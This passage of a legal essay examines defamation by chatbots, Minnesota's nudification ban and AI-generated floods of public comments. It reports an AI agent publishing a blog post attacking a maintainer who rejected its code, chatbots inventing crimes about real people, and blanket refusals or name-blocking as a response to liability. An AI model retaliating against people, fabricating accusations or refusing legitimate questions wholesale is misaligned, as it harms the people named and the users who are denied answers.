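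The model may hold information that contradicts the sentence. If the resident had asked directly whether the member ever took money from a manufacturer, the same model might have answered that there was no record of it. In *Sullivan*, the *Times* had articles in its own files that contradicted the advertisement. The Supreme Court held that having those articles did not prove the newspaper knew of the errors, because Sullivan had to prove the state of mind of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. A model's stored information resembles those files, but no employee was responsible for publishing the sentence about the board member.

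The developer's engineers know that the model sometimes invents accusations, but they know nothing about this one. Courts define recklessness as having serious doubts about the particular statement, so knowing that a system makes errors is not enough. A critic could reply that an editor who printed every article, knowing that one in a hundred was invented, would be reckless about each of them. This reply is strong if the developer has measured a high rate of invented crimes and released the model anyway, but much weaker if the errors are rare and the developer is working to reduce them.

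The analysis changes if the board member sends the developer proof, because an employee then knows that the accusation is false. If the model repeats it to another resident a week later, the board member can argue that the company could have blocked it and that failing to do so looks reckless. The company can answer that no employee decided to publish the sentence again, and that a complaint alone does not prove an accusation false, since people also complain about true ones.

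The resident who posts the sentence under her own name is a publisher, so a court would examine her state of mind. If she believed the sentence, the board member will probably lose, because failing to check a story is not by itself reckless. A private person suing her would have a better chance, since a jury could find it careless to repeat an accusation of bribery based only on a chatbot's output.

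An operator might use an automated network to send 20,000 letters without reading them, and some might contain a false accusation about an official. The operator cannot have doubted a sentence they never saw. Courts treat a deliberate effort to avoid the truth as evidence of actual malice, but an operator who skips the reading to save time is not avoiding a truth they suspect. Under *Sullivan*, then, someone who sends such accusations unread may be safer from liability than someone who reads them first.

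### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first judgment in an American defamation suit over a chatbot's output came in a suit brought by Mark Walters, who hosts a radio programme about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a complaint that a gun rights group had filed against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. When Riehl tried again, it produced a summary in which the group accused Walters of embezzling its money. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it.

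In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds. She held that nobody in Riehl's position could reasonably have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed a message that it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms included a warning about errors, and Riehl already had material that contradicted the summary.

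She also found no fault under either standard. As a nationally syndicated host, Walters was a public figure, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the statement was false or doubted it. He would have lost as a private person too, because OpenAI offered expert testimony about its efforts to reduce errors and he did not show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. He argued in effect that a prudent company would not release a system that makes up statements about people. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because developers would be liable for any error however careful they had been. Walters had also suffered no actual damages, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires of anyone seeking punitive damages.

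The ruling protects developers less than it may seem to. It comes from a trial court, and the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI, since the only reader was a sceptical journalist who had the real document. The ground about readers would not apply if a resident believed the sentence about the board member and voted accordingly. The ground about care depended on what Walters failed to prove, so a plaintiff with better experts could win on it.

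### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleged that its AI systems had falsely described him as a child rapist and a serial sexual abuser, among other things, and had cited invented sources. He says he told Google about false statements as early as 2023, and that strangers who believed the accusations have approached him. He had made similar claims against Meta, which settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on AI bias.

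Google asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's suit, arguing that he had not identified anyone who saw or believed the statements and had not shown actual malice. His most unusual evidence of malice is a set of answers in which the chatbot described its own programming and blamed Google. The theory is that if Google built the system to harm people like him, and the chatbot's answers confirm this, then those answers prove the company's state of mind. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory. The judge called it "sensational", according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

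Starbuck's theory that the chatbot's account of its own programming is evidence of Google's motives has an obvious weakness. The chatbot generates that account in the same way as its account of his life, yet Starbuck needs a jury to distrust it on his biography and trust it on Google's motives. A jury could do this with a human insider, who may lie about one thing and tell the truth about another, but a human insider was present when the decisions were made. The theory also requires that the chatbot speak for Google, because a company's own admissions are good evidence against it, and the chatbot's confession is otherwise not Google's admission.

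On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Delaware requires only that he could conceivably win on them. Starbuck now has the chance to demand internal records and question engineers under oath, which would provide far better evidence of what Google knew than its chatbot's statements. The ruling does not establish that such statements can be used as evidence of a company's knowledge.

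### An agent's attack on a volunteer programmer

Walters and Starbuck objected to a chatbot's answers to questions, but an AI agent can publish an accusation that nobody requested. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because of the project's rules on AI contributions. The agent then published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice against AI and speculated that he felt threatened by it.

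Shambaugh told the story on his blog. An anonymous person later contacted him, claimed to be the agent's operator, and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. They also shared the agent's standing instructions, which included having strong opinions and not backing down. This account is hard to check because the person is anonymous, but Shambaugh thought it more likely than not that the agent had acted without direction.

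Most of the post was opinion, which is not defamatory whoever writes it. If it had also contained a false factual claim, such as that Shambaugh stole code, the operator would be the natural defendant. A jury could find the operator negligent for giving the agent a combative character and a blog and letting it publish without approval, and negligence would be enough if Shambaugh is a private person. But a court might regard the maintainer of a widely used library as a public figure in disputes about that library. Shambaugh would then have to prove that the operator knew the claim was false or doubted it, which is difficult if the operator had not read the post. His case would be stronger after he complained in public, because an operator who then read the post and left it up would have decided to keep those particular words published.

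Other defendants were less involved in writing the post. The developer of the underlying model did not know the blog existed, and Shambaugh would have to show that a careful developer would have trained the model to refuse. The programmers who released the agent software for free knew even less. The company that hosted the blog could probably invoke Section 230, because someone else supplied the post.

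If a human employee had written it in the course of the job, the employer would be liable for it, and the employee's malice would count as the employer's. An AI agent has no malice to attribute to its operator. Shambaugh would first have to identify the operator, probably by asking a court to order the companies that ran the accounts to disclose their records.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

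Minnesota avoided these problems for nudification services by making liability independent of fault. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it or nudifying images for them. The ban covers any altered or generated image of an identifiable individual that shows an intimate part not shown in the original, if a reasonable person would believe it belongs to that individual. The law also bans advertising such services.

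The state's attorney general may seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a hundred images could cost a company $50 million. The person in the picture may also sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages. The text does not make liability depend on whether the company knew about the image, whether the person agreed to it, or whether anyone but the user saw it.

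Human control matters because the ban exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", which the law defines as substantial skill and judgment by a human creator in shaping the output. Someone may therefore use photo-editing software skillfully to make a picture that a service may not generate from a one-line prompt.

#### The evidence of harm

The case for the ban rests largely on testimony that legislators heard in February 2026. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office repeated it to the court in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Three women testified that a man they knew had used family photographs to make pornographic images of them and more than 80 others. One was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work. Another missed two months of work and went into debt. None of them could find out where all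 the images had gone.

The state's figures suggest a large trade. RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organisation, told legislators that 16 nudification websites received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. By June 2025 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had received more than 440,000 reports of child sexual abuse material made with generative AI. Supporters of the ban most often cite an estimate that Grok, xAI's own tool, generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days after a new editing feature appeared, including 23,000 that seemed to depict children. Because "sexualised" is broader than the law's definition of nudified, the estimate does not show how many images would have broken the law.

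#### xAI's objections

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of others without their consent. Its main claim is overbreadth, a doctrine under which a court may strike down a whole law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones.

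According to xAI, Minnesota's nudification law defines intimate parts so broadly that it covers pictures without nudity. With no exception for political, artistic, medical or journalistic work, it could cover a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman. xAI also says the law forbids an adult to nudify her own photograph and duplicates laws that target the people who make or share such images. Because the law doesn't require knowledge, xAI says, it punishes even a provider that bans nudification and enforces the ban.

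The attorney general's office replied that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because the law regulates what a tool can do and xAI describes the results as "images and videos that users create". The state also argued that xAI cannot speak for those users, because it bans them for the same conduct it says the law should allow. It said that satire is safe because nobody would believe the body is real, and that a consenting adult can take an actual nude photograph. The state argued that laws against sharing come too late, because the injury occurs when the image is made and more than half of victims do not know who made it.

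To show knowledge, the state cited xAI's own figures. In 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts, made 70,000 reports to the National Center, and credited its work with 244 arrests. The state argued that a company that can count the abuse "cannot play the proverbial ostrich". The figures show that xAI knows in general that its tool is misused. In *Walters*, Cason held that a company's general awareness of errors did not amount to knowledge of a particular one. The two situations differ mainly in how easily the company could detect the bad output.

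The state also relies on *New York v. Ferber* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that child pornography has no First Amendment protection. But *Ferber* also required some element of knowledge before a state could convict a distributor. Minnesota's law differs in that its penalties are civil, though *Gertz* bars liability without fault in civil defamation suits too. Minnesota's courts could ease the problem by reading the ban on "allowing" nudification to mean knowingly allowing it, but that would also weaken the law against companies that avoid checking for it.

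#### The rulings so far

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an emergency order on 31 July and denied it a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He treated xAI's delay in suing as a sign that it faced no irreparable harm, and found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). MPR News (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues complex.

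On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted xAI an injunction that pauses enforcement during the appeal. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relied on CBS Minnesota. The injunction is surprising given Frank's reasoning. The state had cited *Maixner v. Eidsness*, a 2026 decision in which the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction in a free speech case because the challengers had not proved irreparable harm. The judges presumably saw more merit in xAI's position than Frank did, but nobody outside the court can tell whether they were persuaded by the law's lack of a knowledge requirement, the breadth of the ban or the cost of complying.

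The appeal was still open in November, when the First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff wrote about it in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026). He thinks the Eighth Circuit may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The court could also avoid the question by ruling only on delay, or on whether xAI may assert its users' rights.

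### Negligence, notice or strict liability

Because actual malice is hard to find in a machine's output, reformers have looked for kinds of fault that do not require anyone to have read the words. One is negligent design. A court would ask whether the developer tested how often its model falsely accuses real people of crimes, and whether it took reasonable precautions, such as checking for a source before the model accuses a named person. This test fits *Gertz* and would let a private plaintiff win where Walters lost, if she had evidence of what careful developers do. It would not help the board member, because *Sullivan* requires more than negligence when the plaintiff is an official, and courts do not let plaintiffs avoid that requirement by giving a libel claim another name.

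A negligence rule would chill true answers. The easiest precaution is to build a model that refuses every question about the misconduct of named people, including a resident's question about a board member who really has a fraud conviction. A jury could in principle weigh the harm of such refusals, but it would hear from the person hurt by the false answer and not from the thousands of people whose fair questions were refused.

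Another approach, which Eugene Volokh proposed in a 2023 article on libel by language models, makes liability depend on notice. A person who finds a false accusation sends the developer the output and evidence that it is wrong, and the developer is liable if it then fails to take reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating it. Notice gives the developer the knowledge that *Sullivan* requires, so public officials could use the rule as well as private individuals. The rule suits the agent's blog post particularly well because the post is a fixed page that the agent's operator can take down. A model is harder to correct because it may repeat the accusation in different words. The first victims also have no remedy until they discover what the model has generated about them.

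The danger of liability after notice is that people will complain about true statements. A developer that receives thousands of complaints has little reason to investigate them when it can block the subject. Something similar happened in late 2024, when users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its replies at certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. The block prevented the false statement, but also true statements about Hood and anything about other people with the same name. In its 1997 ruling on Section 230, the appeals court rejected liability after notice for online services partly because it would encourage them to delete whatever anyone complained about. Requiring a complainant to produce strong evidence, or a court's finding that the statement is false, would reduce this risk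 but cause delay.

Strict liability is simplest for victims, who need to prove only what the system produced. *Gertz* rules it out for defamation, with good reason. A developer cannot tell whether a sentence about someone is true just by reading it, so it would have to check every claim about every person or stop generating such claims, much as the bookseller in *Smith* would have had to read his entire stock.

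The case for strict liability is better for nudified images. Software can compare the original picture with the result, and Minnesota's law does not require a company to find out whether the person consented. xAI also told the court that it can switch the feature off selectively, so it need not withdraw Grok to comply. But detection software makes mistakes, and with penalties of up to $500,000 for each one, a cautious company would block pictures well outside the ban, such as a swimsuit advertisement or a medical illustration. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that the tool had changed in the state before Frank ruled. If Grok stopped undressing people, the law was working as legislators intended, but if it also stopped editing lawful photographs, Minnesotans lost speech that the state had no reason to restrict. A requirement of knowledge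 or reasonable care would have given xAI less reason to block those lawful edits.

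## Speech in volumes no individual could produce

Courts apply the fault tests, and most of free speech law, to one statement at a time. They ask whether a particular letter is defamatory or threatening and who is to blame for it. If an operator sent thousands of letters to a proceeding, every one could be lawful, and the letters from other participants might still go almost unread.

Suppose the air district opens a new consultation on the furnace fee and 300 residents write to it. One operator has a model write 30,000 different letters against the fee. The district accepts anonymous comments, so the operator leaves the letters unsigned and impersonates nobody, and no letter contains a threat or a false statement about anyone. The operator has supplied 99% of the record, but few legal rules take that into account.

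| Legal rule | What a court examines | Does the number of letters matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation, threats, incitement | The words of one statement and the fault behind it | No, except to the size of a penalty |
| Fraud and impersonation | Whether a letter deceives or misuses a name | No, each letter is a separate wrong |
| Stalking | Repeated contact aimed at one person | Yes, but the operator is writing to an agency about its work |
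| Damage to computers | Whether messages impaired a machine | Only if the system slows down |
| Rulemaking procedure | Whether the agency answered the significant points | Not in principle |
| Time, place and manner rules | The burden that a way of speaking puts on others | Yes, if the district has adopted such a rule |

Computer law protects machines from large volumes of messages better than it protects the people who have to read them. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers. The California Supreme Court held that this was not trespass on Intel's computers because the emails had not impaired them, and it did not count the time staff spent reading. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), by contrast, a federal appeals court allowed a housebuilder's claim against a union whose calls and emails had clogged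 its phones and inboxes. The operator's 30,000 letters would take up about as much storage as a short video, so they would not slow the district's server, but a clerk who spent two minutes on each would need 1,000 hours.

The number of comments should not matter in rulemaking. American agencies generally have to consider the comments they receive and answer the significant points, but comments are not votes, and a resident with one good argument about smog deserves the same answer as an operator who repeats an argument 10,000 times. The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution does not even oblige officials to listen. In practice, board members do respond to volume. Insiders at the South Coast district told reporters that the flood of emails had almost certainly influenced the vote on the gas appliance rules, according to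 GovTech.

### The rule against equalising voices

Under American law, the government may not limit the operator's speech just so that the residents can be heard. After the Watergate scandal, Congress capped both what people could give to candidates and what they could spend on their own political messages. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the cap on gifts, because large ones may corrupt politicians, but struck down the cap on spending. It called the idea of restricting some speakers to raise the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". In 1990 the Court let Michigan stop corporations from spending their general funds on candidates, partly because of the distorting effect of corporate wealth, but *Citizens United* overruled that decision in 2010.

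Many philosophers think democracy demands more than this. Brown quotes Ronald Dworkin's concern that free speech has little value for ordinary people who have no real chance to be heard. He also cites an estimate that the top 1% of authors on X receive 80% of the views. Attention was therefore very unequal before anyone could generate letters by the thousand, and *Buckley* allows that inequality.

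*Buckley* is less of an obstacle for the air district than it first appears. The case was about people who spent money to reach voters, who could ignore them, whereas the district has to process what it receives. The district can say it limits submissions so its staff can read them all or so it can learn how many residents object to the fee. Neither reason depends on making voices equal. Lawmakers who say they want to stop one side from drowning out the other make their rule much harder to defend.

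### Fake comments before language models

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general's office investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press). An industry group, Broadband for America, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, all in favour of repeal. The companies it hired copied names and addresses they already held, and one used details stolen in a data breach. Among opponents of repeal, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments on his own, and an unidentified group submitted another 1.6 million.

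The fake comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about its net neutrality rules were produced without language models. One student nearly matched an industry campaign, which suggests that cheap automation is in one respect more egalitarian than television advertising. About 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules, more than opposed them, but the commission repealed the rules. According to the industry's internal documents, its campaign was meant to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured, rather than to win a count. Three of the hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million. The New York attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, so they had not broken state law.

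Analysts could still find evidence of public opinion in that record. Ryan Singel, then a fellow at Stanford, set aside form letters and duplicates in *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) and found that 99.7% of roughly 800,000 unique comments opposed the repeal. The method assumed that fake comments repeat one another and real people use their own words, but a language model can produce fake comments that are all different. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health insurance proposal. They made up more than half of all the comments the federal website received. People whom Weiss asked to separate the generated comments from the human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

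### Campaigns since 2025

The evidence in the best-known recent case is mixed. CiviClick's chief executive told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the South Coast region from its own database. If so, 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%, which is believable for an ordinary campaign in which real residents clicked to send a letter drafted by software. But three people told the district that they knew nothing of their letters, which is evidence against that explanation. Advocates also asked the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud, according to Canary Media. The campaign group EcoVote says local officials in North Carolina heard similar denials from constituents after a CiviClick campaign about gas infrastructure.

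According to Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters criticizing a plan by San Francisco Bay Area regulators to require electric replacements for old gas water heaters. A business group, the Bay Area Council, had paid the company. Staff noted the local opposition and recommended a year's delay. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, though neither would say what the money was for. One resident told the San Francisco Chronicle that the letter in their name was forged.

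The Ohio case involved even smaller numbers and no proof of AI. *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the solar farm's developer found at least 34 comments from people who had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county. The state's siting board later refused the permit because of local opposition, although the project met all the other legal requirements (Kowalski, *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*). Advocates quoted in SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) complain that regulators have done little since.

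A person could have typed 85 letters, or 34, in a few days. Fakes on this scale would have gone unnoticed in the net neutrality record, but the South Coast board usually receives only a few comments on an item. Local bodies are therefore the easiest to mislead, and they have the fewest staff to check names. No one has shown that the comments changed the result in any of these cases, because each board also heard from opponents who were undoubtedly real.

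### AI swarms and influence operations

Much of the worry about volume concerns social media. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easy to detect because they repeated the same message on a schedule. A swarm could take part in a gardening group for months before bringing up the furnace fee.

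The harms of speech at this volume are mostly forecasts, which the article calls "conditional claims". Examples include a false impression of majority agreement and a flood of abuse that drives a politician out of public life. The article's main historical evidence is the material that Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of it, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The article argues, however, that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed on such human-run campaigns.

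In an October 2026 follow-up to the forecast, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge and models supply translation and variety. In one state-backed campaign they cite, the operators produced more articles after adopting AI, and readers in a survey experiment found the articles no less credible. Experiments in 2026 showed that small models on ordinary computers can cheaply write short political posts in the voice of an invented person, but nobody has tested these models in a real campaign.

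OpenAI's October 2026 account of the Russian and Iranian operations it had banned from ChatGPT, which The Record describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, fits that expectation. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, with local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of the claims spread widely enough that officials issued denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which appear to have drawn little attention. The parts that required the least volume, a few forgeries and bylines, seem to have spread furthest. But the evidence comes from the company whose tool the operators used, and covers only operations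 it caught.

Large experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds in conversation, though they did not test posting in bulk. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and that chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points.

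The participants in these studies had agreed to hold a conversation, but getting people to do so is harder outside a laboratory. Chen and colleagues (2025) took account of this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, against about $100 by ordinary campaign methods, but that campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily. Posting 30,000 comments does not guarantee 30,000 readers, let alone 30,000 conversations.

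### Can flooding silence people?

*Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017), by Tim Wu, makes the fullest case that free speech law should consider the volume of speech. Wu had earlier argued that courts should not treat the functional work of machines as speech. In the 2017 paper, he argues that American doctrine developed when speech was scarce and the state threatened it by punishing speakers. Speech is now easy to produce, and listeners' attention is scarce. A government or faction that wants to suppress a view can drown out its critics with abuse, distraction or propaganda while leaving them free to speak.

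*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to estimate that Chinese officials produce about 448 million social media posts a year. The posts praise the country and change the subject, especially when a protest seems likely, and rarely argue with critics. Government employees wrote them, so labour costs limited their number. A language model would reduce those costs.

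Wu's argument also has support from philosophers who think the value of speaking depends on the chance of being understood. Brown quotes Matteo Bonotti and Jonathan Seglow, who call free speech without that chance "a liberty without worth". But even if drowning out a speaker does the same harm as banning her speech, the First Amendment gives her no claim against a private operator, because it restricts only government. Wu's argument is therefore a reason for legislatures to act and for courts to give the resulting laws more leeway.

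One reply is that a large volume of speech does not necessarily have much influence. The Internet Research Agency's posts, the Iranian comments and the net neutrality record support this. The reply is persuasive for social media, where people scroll past most of what they could see and a platform's ranking determines what reaches them. It is much weaker for a consultation, because the clerk is supposed to read everything and the 300 residents are competing for her time.

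A second reply is that readers will discount whatever is easy to produce, so a board that knows what software can do will stop being impressed by 30,000 letters. But the board cannot discount only the operator's letters unless it can recognise them. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and others by a language model. *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023) reports that legislators answered the students' letters only about two percentage points more often than the model's. A board that cannot tell the letters apart has to discount all of them, which mostly hurts the 300 residents who wrote their own.

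The most serious objection to a volume rule is that the officials applying it may have a motive to suspect that mass opposition to them is artificial. Popular movements also produce sudden bursts of similar messages, and the defendant in *Pulte* was a trade union in a labour dispute. Schroeder and colleagues concede in *Science* that it is difficult to tell popular movements from artificial campaigns, and that governments could use badly designed mandates against their opponents.

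### Sound trucks, robocalls and comment limits

Courts have long allowed some limits on how much speech people can push at others. In the 1940s, campaigners drove trucks with loudspeakers through American towns. *Saia v. New York* (1948) struck down an ordinance that let a police chief decide who could use a loudspeaker, because it set no standards for his decision. A year later, in *Kovacs v. Cooper*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban in Trenton, New Jersey, on trucks that emitted "loud and raucous" noise. Justice Hugo Black dissented, pointing out that people who own no newspaper or radio station may need a cheap way to reach the public. Automated letters appeal to a tenants' group with no money for the same reason.

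The modern test for rules on the time, place or manner of speech comes from *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a case about the volume of concerts in Central Park. Such a rule is valid if it does not depend on content, is narrowly tailored to a significant public interest and leaves people ample other ways to communicate. The government need not choose the least restrictive method.

Suppose the district accepts one comment of up to 2,000 words from each person in each consultation. The limit applies to supporters and opponents alike, and it serves the district's interest in reading what it receives. The operator can still publish the other 29,999 letters online, buy advertisements or speak at the hearing. Courts routinely let city councils limit speakers to a few minutes each for similar reasons, so the rule would probably survive a legal challenge. It would be hard to enforce, though,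 because the district accepts anonymous comments and cannot tell that one person sent 30,000 of them.

Ireland provides examples of milder options. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the office hearing appeals over access to environmental information stopped taking them by email in 2026. Appeals must now come by post or through a web form with a word limit. Officials hoped this would discourage long AI-written appeals, although one noted that anyone can paste generated text into a form, and another worried about people with disabilities and those who are not "tech savvy". Each appeal costs €50, which deters bulk submissions better than a word limit does but would also deter many of the 300 residents if the air district copied it. The office told the website that it had no evidence of automated appeals. Its difficulty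 was with long, poor-quality appeals from real people.

Robocall law is the most developed American limit on automated speech. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars calls to mobile phones that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has consented or there is an emergency. Recipients can claim $500 for each call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully. Political consultants challenged the act in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). The Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls collecting government debts because it favoured one subject, but left the general ban in place.

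In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million, though a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The commission's reading is the natural one, but since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), trial courts have been free to interpret the act for themselves.

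The act reduces the volume of calls without capping their number. Even one call without consent is unlawful, and consent is hard to obtain in bulk. This works for calls to personal phones, but it cannot work for a consultation, because the agency has invited everyone to write.

### California's limit on automated participation

California has gone further than any of these models with SB 1159, which passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0 in final votes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with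 ordinary participation by a natural person". A separate provision forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a human took part.

The ban on pretending targets the conduct that officials in the Bay Area and at the South Coast district complained about. It would not clearly cover the operator in the example, whose anonymous letters name nobody, unless a letter claims to come from "a renter with two children". It also applies only to knowing violations, so a consultant who believed a supplier's assurance that every resident had agreed might escape liability, as the broadband companies did in New York.

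The volume clause takes account of the 30,000 letters, but the consequences of exceeding its limit are unclear. The operator loses the clause's protection, yet the act sets no penalty and does not expressly allow the agency to delete the letters. The district might argue that an AI system submitted them and has no right to comment. The operator would answer that a human submitted them using AI, as people once submitted form letters using a photocopier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) described the bill's effect as "not entirely clear", since no agency was treating AI systems as people.

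The act also doesn't say how many letters are ordinary. A resident who comments on every item of every meeting already exceeds what most people do. Without a number, officials will decide what is ordinary, and that discretion was the defect in *Saia*. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, warned the committee that an agency could declare an inconvenient person to be an AI, and that checking whether a commenter is human would mean questioning people who are entitled to comment under an alias. They added that lawful campaigns already send thousands of comments and that researchers may need to send the same records request to every agency in the state.

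The act lets agencies use the detection tools that another California law requires large AI developers to provide. Those tools cover images, audio and video, so they might expose a fabricated speaker on a video call, but most comments arrive as text.

An agency can reduce its workload without excluding anyone. Software can group the 30,000 letters by argument, so that staff answer perhaps 40 distinct points once each. It can group the residents' letters the same way, and an argument that only one resident made still gets its own answer. This removes most of the advantage of sending more letters. The agency can then no longer use the letters to gauge public opinion, but they were never a good measure of it, because the people who write to regulators are not typical. A district that wants to know what residents think can survey a random sample of them.

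### Private caps

Private bodies can limit volume without satisfying *Ward*. Since 2023, Amazon has limited authors on its Kindle publishing service to three new titles a day. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. The announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the cap as a stopgap.

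Submissions rose in October to 42,152, then a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The increase of about 4% slightly exceeded the average monthly growth of the previous two years. One month cannot show what would have happened without a cap, and some authors may have hurried to use their allowance. Still, the figure suggests that most of the growth came from many people submitting a little more, which a limit on the heaviest users cannot stop. Co-authors can also take turns submitting. A limit of one comment each would have the same weakness if ordinary residents all began writing to the air district with a chatbot's help, although the district would have little reason to object to hearing from them.

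The cap on papers is workable because authors submit under their own names through registered accounts. Moderators do not have to judge whether a paper is good, but a productive scientist with three good papers must hold one back.

### Proof of being a person

A limit per person requires a way to recognise individual people. The simplest is to demand identity documents, but that would end anonymous comment, which American law has long protected. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a less intrusive cryptographic method. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who has no credential yet, then issues one to her phone. When she comments on the furnace fee, the phone proves to the district that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also sends the district a code that stays the same each time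 she returns but differs from the codes sent to other websites. The district can then accept one comment per code without learning her name. The issuer knows who she is but cannot see where she uses the credential.

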